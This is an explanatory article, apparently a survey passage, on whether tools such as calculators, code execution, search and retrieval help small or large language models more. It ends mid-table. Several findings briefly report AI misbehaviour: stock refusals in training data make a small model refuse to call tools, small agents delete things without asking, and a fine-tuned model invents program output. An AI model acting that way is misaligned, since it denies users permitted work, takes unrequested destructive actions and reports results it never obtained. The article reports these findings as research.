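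One sentence in the paper reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without a calculator, and 0.8 after the calculator has returned 0.29. The loss on that token falls by ln 16, or 2.77. The formula takes a weighted average of the loss over the next five tokens, with a weight of one third on the first, so the average falls by 0.92 if nothing else changes. The calculator call would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not 1.

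The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same text with the surviving calls inserted. Nobody had to label the data, but a result can make text easier to predict without being useful. For example, a search inserted in a line about catching "this fast train to success" returned an article about a song called "Fast Train", yet it lowered the loss by 0.92. The method was also wasteful for some tools, as more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

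On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4 percent, compared with 14.8 percent when the researchers switched off its tool calls and 14.0 percent for the much larger GPT-3. The original GPT-J scored 7.5 percent, so training on calculator results seems to have improved the model's own arithmetic a little. On trivia questions, where Toolformer mostly used a simple Wikipedia search, GPT-3 still did much better, scoring 65.9 percent to Toolformer's 48.8 percent.

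Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Tools other than Wikipedia search began to help at about 775 million parameters. Wikipedia search also helped smaller models, possibly because it was easier to use. The gain from tools was still large for a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

That threshold is now mainly of historical interest because it came from old models and one training method. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller networks, with at most 0.6 million parameters, to look facts up in a database. Those networks did nothing else, and every question followed a fixed template, so the size a model needs depends heavily on how hard the tool is to use.

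### Reinforcement learning on whole attempts

Toolformer made at most one call per question, and its training examples never used one tool's output as the input to another. It therefore had no examples from which to learn, for instance, to check the date before searching for a footballer's current team. Reinforcement learning can teach such sequences because it trains the model on whole attempts.

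In the version that Cheng and colleagues describe, the model makes several attempts at each problem and can call tools repeatedly along the way. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative one less probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

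This method doesn't identify which calls were useful, so it makes every call in a successful attempt more probable, even a pointless one. Over many problems, though, useful calls appear in successful attempts more often. The text that tools return needs separate treatment because the model didn't write it. Lin and Xu (2025) explain in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a method called Search-R1 leaves retrieved text out of the loss, which makes training more stable.

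Rewarding tool use directly can make training collapse, and it doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Lin and Xu gave correct attempts a small bonus for running code early, and training collapsed. When all the attempts at a problem are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then makes this small difference as large as the usual difference between right and wrong answers, and about half of the correct attempts get a negative advantage. Adding a limited bonus after the division prevented the collapse. The model then first used code around token 1,000 instead of token 4,000 and ran it 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

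Even rewarding a model for results can encourage too many tool calls. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports that models rewarded only for completing tasks overused their tools, while models rewarded only for precise calls left tasks unfinished. Cheng and colleagues reward only the final answer and choose very hard maths problems, which give the model a reason to use code.

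Developers often fine-tune a model on examples before reinforcement learning to teach it the format. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, made such examples by adding one to five errors to working Python code and recording the edits that would undo them. After fine-tuning models on these examples, they used reinforcement learning to train them on harder repairs. Models of up to 3 billion parameters fixed more code by editing and testing it step by step than by answering directly. Training them to reason in text brought no such improvement.

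Training of this kind can also distort the measured gain from a tool. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, Cheng and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models that had learned to reason in text but not with code. Merely offering them Python seems to have disrupted their reasoning. The 30-billion-parameter model's score fell from 66 to 58 percent, although it made almost no calls to Python, and the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.3 to 50.3 percent.

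Fine-tuning the smaller model on tool-using attempts lowered its score without tools from 54.3 to 34.1 percent, because it kept writing programs and inventing their output. Adding text-only attempts to the training data brought the score back up to 49 percent. If a researcher compares a model like this with and without the tool, much of the apparent gain could come from the model having become worse at working without it.

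With reinforcement learning added, the two models scored 96.7 and 99.2 percent with tools on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show much about whether the larger model uses tools better.

### Storing facts or looking them up

Houliston and colleagues prove a limit on how much model size can help with factual recall, which bears on whether a larger model could manage without tools.

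Take a database with |N| people and several attributes, such as birthplace and occupation, and let attribute a have |Vₐ| possible values. A network with P parameters of b bits each can have at most 2^(bP) different settings. To memorise any possible database, it needs a different setting for each one, so

P ≥ (|N| / b) · Σ log₂|Vₐ|

where the sum runs over the attributes. The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of people.

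In their experiments, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to 31.2 bits per person. Earlier experiments suggest that trained models store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorising these four facts about 8 billion people would take around 125 billion parameters. This limit may be hard to avoid. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites a finding that running a network's layers repeatedly doesn't raise the 2-bit capacity. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) constructs networks whose size grows with the number of facts at the theoretical minimum rate.

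A model that can query the database needs far fewer parameters. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer every question, and that its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people in the database. The model only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, copy the name into a query and copy the result into its answer.

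The experiments mostly fit the theory. To recall 95 percent of the facts, small networks without a database needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. With a database, the required size levelled off at around 1,000 facts. Below that number, networks tended to memorise the facts even though they could look them up, and they did badly on new databases. With more facts, they learned the general rule for writing a query.

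The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The facts are independent, so knowing one doesn't help with another. Real facts often follow patterns, and networks needed fewer parameters when relatives shared the same birthplace, address and occupation.
- The database is complete and correct, and every question follows a known template.
- The small transformer exists, but the proof doesn't show that training will find it.

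For a fixed list of facts, a database is a substitute for model size. A model large enough to hold the whole list gains no accuracy from looking things up. The database improves accuracy at every model size only if the list keeps growing or changing.

Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising thousands of new facts made the models worse at a general language test, especially the smaller models. Learning to query a database did almost no harm, and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts. However, the models that memorised the facts could answer without waiting for a database.

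### Solutions too long to write out

Lin and Xu make a similar argument about computation. They begin with a function whose outputs are random but fixed, so nobody can work out an output without looking it up. A model without access to the function can only guess, and its chance of being right is 2^−m for an m-bit output, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for 256 bits. A model that can call the function gets the right output every time.

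Reinforcement learning on text alone can only strengthen attempts that the model sometimes makes, so it wouldn't help with a function the model never computes correctly. But few real functions are like this. For example, a model could in principle carry out multiplication, or even a cryptographic hash, by following the published steps.

Their second argument, which holds even if that is true, is about how many tokens the steps take to write. Suppose a problem requires checking every number up to 10 million. A Python loop can do this in a few dozen tokens, however many numbers there are. Writing out each check in text takes at least 10 million tokens, and the models in their experiments could write at most 16,384. So for any limit on length, there are problems that a model can solve by running code but not by carrying out the same procedure in text.

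Lin and Xu's theorem applies only when the model follows the same procedure. A model can add the numbers from 1 to 10 million with the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead of a loop, and the theorem doesn't rule this out because Lin and Xu count it as a different strategy. A more capable model may find more of these shortcuts. It may also do more work per token, and so solve larger problems within the same token limit. Lin and Xu's argument assumes that the tool is always right and leaves out the program's running time.

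Lin and Xu tested Qwen3-8B with and without Python on 512 hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem. The model solved 15.4 percent of the problems only with Python and 1.8 percent only without it. Even on the problems least suited to a standard algorithm, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead. It sometimes used code to test a guess on small cases before looking for a proof.

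Some of that lead may come from training, since the paper labels only the model with Python as trained with reinforcement learning in this comparison. The length limit also restricts the text model more. Current models can write much longer solutions, so they should be able to solve some of these problems in text alone.

### Long chains of reasoning

Tools can also help with computations short enough for a model to write out in full, because even these can have many steps where the model could make a mistake. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested this with randomly generated logic problems that were very unlikely to be in any training data ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution").

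Each problem has a hidden formula made of many terms. Every term has its own on/off switch and depends on three of 12 input bits. A term equals 1 if its switch is on and all three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and must find the three bits in the next term. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right 0.45 percent of the time.

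In every example, the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off. The model can therefore calculate what the known terms contribute and remove it from the output, which leaves the value of the next term. For instance, if two known terms equal 1, they cancel out, so an output of 1 means the next term equals 1. Its three bits must then all be 1 in that example, and the model can identify them by comparing several such examples.

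Increasing the depth, g, requires more calculation but not more examples. About half of the known switches are on in each example, so at depth 255 the model has to evaluate roughly 4,080 terms. If it got each one right 99.9 percent of the time, it would get them all right less than 2 percent of the time.

Koplow and colleagues gave OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 these problems with and without code execution. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts:

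| Depth | Sol, no code | Sol, code | Opus, no code | Opus, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255 failed because of overloaded servers.)

Code execution adds nothing to Sol's score at depth 15 but adds 97 points at depth 127. Without code, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters had fallen to about chance by depth 31. So a stronger model can solve moderately deep problems without the tool, but even these frontier models needed it on deep enough ones. A benchmark with only shallow problems would show no benefit to Sol from code execution.

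Code might have helped by making the method clearer or by giving the model extra turns to correct itself, rather than by doing the calculation. To check, the researchers let the two Qwen3 models solve a step at depth 31 with code. They then kept the program and its output in each model's input, gave it new examples at depth 32 and told it that it could no longer run anything. After a first answer and three revisions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0 percent and the 30-billion-parameter model 0.4 percent. Even with a working program in their input, the models did no better than guessing when they couldn't run it.

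This is good evidence that running code matters on this task, but the task suits code unusually well because its rules are explicit and a short program can apply them at any depth. The researchers also supplied the correct earlier terms at every step, so they didn't test whether a model could recover a whole formula without its mistakes building up. Running code should help less when the hard part of a problem is deciding what to calculate.

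Size still mattered when both Qwen3 models could run code. At depth 127, the 30-billion-parameter model often needed to run only one program. The 4-billion-parameter model usually had to read the result or error message and fix its code, sometimes several times, to solve the problem reliably. The larger model's advantage in using code would therefore look bigger in a test that allowed only one run than in a test that allowed ten.

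## Whether tools help small models or large ones more

The gain from a tool could shrink as models grow, because tools supply what small models lack. It could also increase with model size, because using a tool takes skill. A model has to notice that the tool would help, call it correctly and interpret the result, and a small model may fail at any of these steps. Toolformer showed something like this second pattern in very small models, as most of its tools did not help models below about 775 million parameters.

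A common pitch for tools is that a small, cheap model with good enough tools can do the work of a large one. Bellam tested this on coding agents in an unusually careful study.

### Nine models searching for code

Each model received a real bug report or feature request for a Python project and had to name the functions that needed changing. A run counted as a success if the model's first ten answers included every function changed in the real fix. Bellam used 500 such tasks from SWE-bench and ran each model five times per task in every main condition. Bellam fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before drawing the tasks, and registered them publicly before reading any results.

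All the models could search the project for exact text, read files and list folders. The tools under test were added to these. One was a semantic search, which returned the ten pieces of code closest in meaning to a query. The others looked up functions by name and followed the links between them, such as which function calls which. The placebo tools looked the same as the real ones but returned random code from the same project.

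| Model (parameters) | Basic tools (%) | With added tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain from placebo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 | 7.2 | 5.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9 | 16.6 | 7.7 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4 | 21.4 | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 22.5 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2 | 35.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (5.1 billion) | 14.6 | 22.6 | 8.1 | −4.4 |
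| Gemma 4 E4B (8 billion) | 18.8 | 25.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6 | 22.7 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

(Some gains differ slightly from the gap between the scores because of rounding.)

The tools helped small models more than large ones. The average gain at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters was 6.3 points higher than at 32 billion (95 percent interval 3.9 to 8.9). The gain was smaller at 32 billion whether measured in points, errors removed or log-odds. From 0.6 to 4 billion, the gain rose in points and errors removed but not in log-odds. The placebo had no effect on most models and hurt two small ones, so the gain came from what the tools returned rather than from the extra options or turns. Nearly all of the gain came from the semantic search, which runs on a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model, so part of what a small model gained was that model's knowledge.

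Even with the tools, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 points below the 32-billion one without them, in a comparison for which Bellam added 750 tasks. The size of the gap depended on the prompt. On the original 500 tasks it was 7.4 points with the main prompt, but 4.3 and 0.4 with two rewordings. The 14-billion-parameter model with the tools did beat the 32-billion one without them, scoring 35.4 percent against 28.9, but that comparison was not preregistered.

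*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of tools making up for size. It tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on GAIA, a set of questions that often require searching, reading files and calculating. With reasoning turned on, the small model with tools scored 21.8 percent, while the large one without tools scored 11.5 percent. On competition maths, the small model with tools scored 40 percent and the large one without them 45 percent. A larger model can do more maths without tools, but it still needs them to read files it hasn't been given.

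### Seeing the answer and acting on it

Bellam explains the size trend by splitting the gain into exposure and conversion. Exposure is how often the tools' output includes all the functions the model is looking for, and conversion is how often the model acts on an answer it has been shown.

Larger models had less to gain in exposure because they already found the right code more often with only the basic tools. The right functions appeared on screen in 27 percent of those runs for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 37 percent for the 4-billion one and 63 percent for the 32-billion one.

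To measure conversion, Bellam inserted a ten-line search result before the model's first turn. Some of the lines named the right functions, while a control version listed only irrelevant ones. Seeing the right lines raised the success rate by 6.9 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 16.4 at 4 billion and 21.4 at 32 billion. These gains understate how well the large model uses an answer, because it would often have found the functions anyway. Adjusting for that gives conversion rates of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, with the smallest model mostly submitting something other than the answer it was shown.

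The information does seem to get into the small models. Bellam traced the effect of the inserted line and found that, at all three sizes, it reached the point where the model writes its answer. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model favoured the right function over a decoy on only 72 percent of tasks, compared with 93 percent at 4 billion and nearly 100 percent at 32 billion.

If a tool only helps by showing answers, its gain should be roughly the added exposure times the conversion rate:

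| Qwen3 model | Exposure with basic tools (%) | Exposure added by tools (points) | Conversion | Product (points) | Measured gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 27 | 23.5 | 0.09 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| 4B | 37 | 23.2 | 0.24 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 32B | 63 | 5.3 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The products underestimate the gains, especially for the small models. Bellam warns that the conversion rates describe the use of one inserted search result, and real tools can show an answer several times in a form that is easy to copy. But the products correctly rise and then fall with model size. From 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the added exposure stays the same while conversion more than doubles, so the gain rises. From 4 to 32 billion, conversion improves by two thirds but the added exposure falls by more than three quarters, so the gain falls.

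For this reason, gains can be largest for mid-sized models. Suppose a model finds a share s of the answers by itself, acts on a share s of the answers it is shown, and has a tool that shows it every answer. The tool then adds about s(1 − s), which is 9 points when s is 0.1, 25 points when s is 0.5, and 9 points again when s is 0.9. The gain is small at both ends because a weak model rarely acts on what the tool shows it, while a strong model already finds most answers by itself. Real curves will be less regular (the 14-billion-parameter model gained more than the 8-billion one), and the peak's position will depend on how hard the task is.

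### Memory, formatting and unfinished runs

Several things other than tool use could have produced the pattern. The models may have seen the fixes in training, since the projects are public and the tasks date from 2012 to 2023. Bellam checked by giving the models only the bug report, with no access to the code. Four of the six Qwen models still scored more than half of what they scored with the basic tools, including the 32-billion-parameter model, which got 16.1 percent from the report alone. Memory probably isn't the main reason for these scores, because bug reports often name the function at fault. On 300 tasks newer than any of the models, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 17.7 percent from the report alone and 18.7 percent with the basic tools. The added tools raised scores on these new tasks by 11.4 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.7 points at 32 billion, so the size trend held.

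Answer format is a more serious problem. The small models often failed to write a location in the required form, and the added tools print locations that a model can copy. The 4-billion-parameter model gave at least one valid location in 44 percent of runs with the basic tools and 83 percent with the added ones. Counting only runs with a valid answer cuts the gain to between 1 and 3 points for every Qwen model except the 14-billion-parameter one. So part of the small models' gain comes from help with formatting, but not all of it, because the placebo tools print locations in the same form and don't help. When Bellam asked only for the right files, which are easier to write down, the gain was 18.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 at 32 billion.

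The Gemma results add less support than they appear to. Gemma 4 12B never submitted an answer in 55 percent of its runs, usually because it was still exploring when it reached the limit of 30 steps, and doubling the limit hardly helped. We can therefore infer little from its tiny gain about whether larger models need these tools.

The difference also narrows when reasoning, which was off in the main runs, is turned on. The gain from tools then fell from 10.1 to 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters and from 7.3 to 4.8 at 14 billion, so the two sizes gained almost equally. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

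### When tools do nothing for weak models, or hurt them

Other experiments suggest that tools help stronger models more. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), researchers gave models a sandboxed computer where they could run code and manage files. Strong models improved in all six areas tested, by as much as 15.5 percent in mathematics, while weaker models often did worse with the computer than without it.

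Small models sometimes fail to use tools mainly because they haven't been trained to call them. Emanuilov (2025), in *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, tested Bulgarian models with 2.6, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 120 requests, half of which required a tool call. The smallest model never made a call, so it scored 50 percent by being right on the requests that didn't need one. Training on about 10,000 example conversations raised its score to 78.8 percent. The same training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 78.3 to 86.7 percent and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 86.7 to 87.5 percent. These scores measure correct calling, not how much the tools help with a task, but they suggest that when only larger models can use tools, the cause can be mostly a lack of training. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models on practice tasks they produce themselves,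 also reports the largest improvements in calling for the smallest models.

Training data can also make small models worse at using tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that stock refusals in popular public datasets had taught a small model not to call tools, which cut its score on a standard test of tool calling from 88.0 to 31.4 percent. Filtering out the refusals brought the score back to 84.8 percent. The same paper reports that small models that can call tools still misuse them, for instance by deleting things without asking or repeating an action that has already changed something. Training mostly fixed this for familiar tools but only partly for new ones.

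The clearest case of harm comes from *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (Hellin, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The agents answered 514 questions about digital building models, the files in which architects record walls, doors and materials. Every agent could write and run Python. The researchers then added documentation for the relevant Python library, tools written by hand, or tools written by an AI system.

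| Addition | GLM 4.7 (32 billion active parameters) | GLM 4.5 Air (12 billion active) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Documentation | 56.6% | 30.6% |
| Hand-written tools | 55.4% | 15.4% |
| AI-written tools | 55.4% | 23.8% |

Neither documentation nor hand-written tools made any difference to the stronger model. The weaker one gained about 5 points from the documentation and lost about 10 from the tools. It kept calling them without making progress until it ran out of turns, and it left half the questions unanswered. A tool written in advance relies on assumptions about how the data is organised, and these files vary a lot. The width of a door may be under "Width", "Rough Width" or the German "Breite". When a tool returned nothing useful, the stronger model could write its own code instead.

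By the definition used so far, the hand-written tools complement model strength, because their effect rises from −10 points for the weaker model to about zero for the stronger one. But they helped neither model, so being a complement doesn't make them worth using. The two models also come from different generations, so size isn't the only difference between them.

Tools can hurt larger models too. With reasoning turned off, Żywot and colleagues found that tools lowered scores on graduate-level science questions by 5 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.5 for Qwen3-32B. They attribute the drop to needless searches, whose results replaced correct knowledge the models already had. With reasoning on, the smaller model lost 4.5 points and the larger one lost 1.

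### Stronger models that don't try the tools

So far the models have known what their tools were for. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, studied whether models discover a useful tool by themselves. In their game, a model must open about ten locked doors within a limited number of actions. Searching a door yields a random key and a fragment of some material. The model can go on searching until it has all the keys, or it can combine the right two fragments into a machine that produces whichever key it needs. The chance of success breaks down exactly as

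S = C × R × E + G

C (curiosity) is the chance that the model collects the right fragments. R (recognition) is the chance that it builds the machine once it has them, and E (efficiency) is the chance that it then wins. G is the chance that it wins without the machine.

Success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with model size, but recognition fell. Claude Opus built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku, and Qwen3.5-27B built it less often than Qwen3.5-4B.

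A second experiment tested recognition alone. The models had to do long division and could call between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names. Every tool returned "no result". The researchers scored each run as if each tool in turn had been the one that gave the answer, so the recognition score is the share of tools that a model tried before answering.

| Qwen3.5 model | Recognition (%) | Recognition when told that one tool works (%) |
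|---|---|---|
| 2B | 29 | 42 |
| 4B | 10 | 28 |
| 9B | 5 | 24 |
| 27B | 2 | 60 |

The 27-billion-parameter model had little reason to try the tools in the first column, so that column doesn't show that large models are bad with them. It solved 157 of 180 problems by hand, and nothing in the prompt suggested that a tool called "k" would do long division. The 2-billion-parameter model solved 35 by hand and tried the tools because it had no better option. Once the prompt said that exactly one tool could solve the problem, the largest model tried more tools than any other, even though it could still do most of the divisions itself.

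Other models did misjudge their own ability. Qwen3-32B solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it tried only 6 percent of the tools without the hint and 85 percent with it. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues think middling models are confident enough to skip the tools but not good enough to do without them. They base this on counts of tool calls and reading some of the runs, and they haven't tested it by changing a model's confidence. If they're right, adding one sentence to the prompt could recover some of the gain missing from larger models in tool experiments.

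### Tools that one model writes for another

Writing tools and using them are different skills, and a larger model is not necessarily better at writing them. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do both. In half of its training, the model was given four solved examples of a type of puzzle and wrote a Python function for that type, with a short description of the inputs. In the other half, it had to solve new puzzles by calling such functions, relying only on their descriptions. Part of the reward for writing a function depended on whether a model could call it to solve puzzles harder than the examples.

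The researchers then gave the 4-billion-parameter model's tools to a 30-billion-parameter model. Across 25 tasks, the larger model averaged 76.6 percent with these tools and 70.2 percent with tools it had written itself. More than half of the 6.4-point gain came from the 13 kinds of puzzle on which the small model had trained. On ten kinds the small model had never seen, the larger model's score rose only from 71.9 to 74.5 percent. The largest gain was on questions about tables of up to 5,000 rows, where the score rose from 0.7 to 38.8 percent.

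A much smaller model, with 350 million parameters, also gained. Without tools, it scored 11.6 percent on the unseen puzzles. It scored 23.4 percent with tools from the 4-billion-parameter model before that model's training, 41.5 percent with tools from the untrained 30-billion-parameter model, and 42.9 percent with tools from the trained 4-billion-parameter model. Even a model below Toolformer's old threshold can therefore gain a lot from a tool, if the tool does nearly all the work of the task and is simple to call.

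Tam and colleagues don't report the 30-billion-parameter model's score on these 25 tasks without tools, so we can't compare its gain with the small model's. The experiment does show that a small specialist can improve a larger model's tools, and that the larger model does better as a result. This suggests that tools and size aren't simply alternatives.

### Trusting a tool that is wrong

All these gains depend on the tool returning correct output. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of three tools for 14 models and counted how often the false content ended up in the final answer. The tools were a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a code interpreter. For example, the search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one, or the interpreter might return a number that was too large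 by some factor.

On average, models adopted 68 percent of plausible errors from search, 40 percent from summaries and 36 percent from code. Trusting a search engine is often reasonable, so the researchers also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. The false result still replaced the right answer in 56 percent of cases for search, 27 percent for summaries and 34 percent for code. Four more advanced models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the false search results and gave up 33 to 40 percent of their right answers.

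Larger models were usually more resistant, though not always. This table compares models of two sizes from the same family, by the percentage of plausible false results that they adopted:

| Smaller and larger model | Search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 81.9 and 75.7 | 42.2 and 38.6 | 52.2 and 37.9 |
| Gemma 4, 12B and 31B | 78.9 and 66.0 | 61.4 and 22.5 | 21.0 and 20.4 |
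| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 81.4 and 77.2 | 54.9 and 28.6 | 54.6 and 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, nano and mini | 83.4 and 72.0 | 40.5 and 23.9 | 60.4 and 48.8 |

Model size helped most with summaries, helped a little with search, and made no consistent difference with code. Model family mattered more than size with code. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, adopted 5 percent of the false code results, while GPT-OSS-120B adopted 58 percent.

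When the two Qwen3 models that show their reasoning adopted a false result from the interpreter, they had first mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of cases and written down the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. Across search and code, only about 4 percent of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. The source of a false result seems to matter a great deal. Six models adopted 40 percent of false results from the interpreter but only 2 percent when the same output came from the user, although these conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool.

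Telling models to verify conflicting results reduced their adoption of altered results from 40 to 30 percent for code and from 75 to 70 percent for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. The test was harsh in one respect: the researchers altered all the results consistently, so a second search would have confirmed the first.

Overreliance on tools can hurt a strong model more, because it has more right answers to lose. GPT-OSS-120B solved 89.3 percent of the arithmetic problems without the interpreter, so a perfect interpreter can add at most 10.7 points. With an interpreter that is always wrong in this way, it loses 59.2 percent of its right answers, or about 53 points. The interpreter must therefore be right about 83 percent of the time for the gains to offset the losses. Qwen3-30B solved only 65.6 percent without help and lost 52.2 percent of those answers,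 so its interpreter needs to be right only half the time. Real interpreters are far more reliable than either threshold, but search engines and other language models may not be.

### What makes a tool a substitute or a complement

Whether a tool helps small models or large ones more depends first on whether the larger models tested can do the tool's job without it. If they can, the tool replaces something they already do and adds less for them, as semantic search did for models that could already find the code. If none of the models can, they all start equally low without the tool, and those that use its output best gain most. The answer can change with task difficulty. In Koplow and colleagues' logic problems, a frontier model needed code only for the deep ones.

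The second is how much skill it takes to use the tool's output. Copying 9.05 from a calculator or calling a function that solves the whole puzzle takes almost none. Choosing among ten similar pieces of code or recovering when a tool fails on an oddly labelled building takes more. The more judgment a tool requires, the larger a model must be to benefit from it, and the more likely a weak model is to do worse with the tool than without it. Better training or a simpler tool can let smaller models benefit.

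Whether a tool helps small or large models more depends on what other tools they have. When Bellam replaced the basic search tools with a plain command line, the 32-billion-parameter model found the code without the added tools about half as often as before. The added tools then raised its score by 10.2 points instead of 2.6, and the 4-billion-parameter model's by 12.8. Most of the size trend disappeared, although the models and the added tools were the same. Whether a tool is a "substitute" or a "complement" therefore depends on the task and the setup. A developer deciding whether a large model needs a tool should first check how often the model fails without it.

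## Internet access and knowledge stored outside the model

A model of any size has to look up facts that are newer than its training data, such as a tax rate that a town set after training ended. A larger model should need to look up fewer older facts, because its weights store more of them, but it may also be better at searching and at evaluating the results. The gain from outside knowledge could therefore shrink or grow with model size, depending partly on how the model accesses that knowledge.

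The simplest method is retrieval from a fixed store. A developer splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector. When a question comes in, a program converts it into a vector too, finds the passages with the nearest vectors and adds their text to the model's input. The model doesn't decide what to look up. The program can retrieve only what the developer put in the store, so if the tax tables there are from last year, the model gets last year's rates.

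A single web search replaces the store with a search engine's index, which changes all the time. The model writes one query, and the harness adds the top results to the model's input. This is usually enough to find a town's current tax rate.

Browsing takes many steps. The agent reads search results, opens pages, follows links, rewrites its query and decides when it has found enough. To learn which town in a county raised its tax in the same year its library closed, an agent might have to read dozens of pages, and it has to keep track of which towns it has ruled out.

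### Early results on retrieval and model size

*Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model that looks up similar passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens while it predicts text. Retrieval lowered its loss by about the same amount at every size from 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

A gain that is constant in loss can look like a growing one when converted into model size or compute, because larger models need a greater multiple of compute for the same drop in loss. This could explain the figures that Davidson and colleagues calculated from the same experiments, in which retrieval helped a small model as much as 8 times the compute would, and a larger model as much as 17 times. Suppose the size term in the scaling law, A/N^a, adds 1.0 to a small model's loss and 0.5 to the loss of a model ten times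 larger (so a is 0.3), and retrieval lowers both losses by 0.2. To match this through size alone, the small model would need 2.1 times as many parameters and the large one 5.5 times as many.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to search and read the web through a text-only browser. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size for the models with a browser, but not for plain GPT-3.

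In *Internet-Augmented Language Models through Few-Shot Prompting for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) gave language models Google Search results without extra training, by putting the results in the prompt with a few examples of how to use them. Models with search beat models of the same size without it, and sometimes beat larger ones. Small models used the results less well than large ones, but they narrowed the gap when they wrote several answers from different pages and picked the most probable.

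Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) wrote roughly 14,000 questions for *When Not to Trust Language Models* and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Without retrieval, larger models answered more questions about popular subjects correctly, but hardly any more about obscure ones. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, where a small model with retrieval could outperform a far larger one without it. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made answers worse by supplying a misleading passage. The researchers therefore had the models retrieve only when the subject was obscure, which improved accuracy and saved computation.

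These results suggest that retrieval substitutes for model size on well-known facts, while models of every size tested need it for rare ones. The largest models in these studies are small by current standards, so today's largest models can probably recall many of the rarer facts without retrieval.

### Browsing without a plan

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed *BrowseComp* to test browsing over many steps. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question describes a person or publication through several loosely related facts, none of which would work alone as a search query. Question writers also tried to solve each other's questions and gave up on about 70 percent of them after two hours.

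These were the original results:

| Model | Browsing | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 0.9% |
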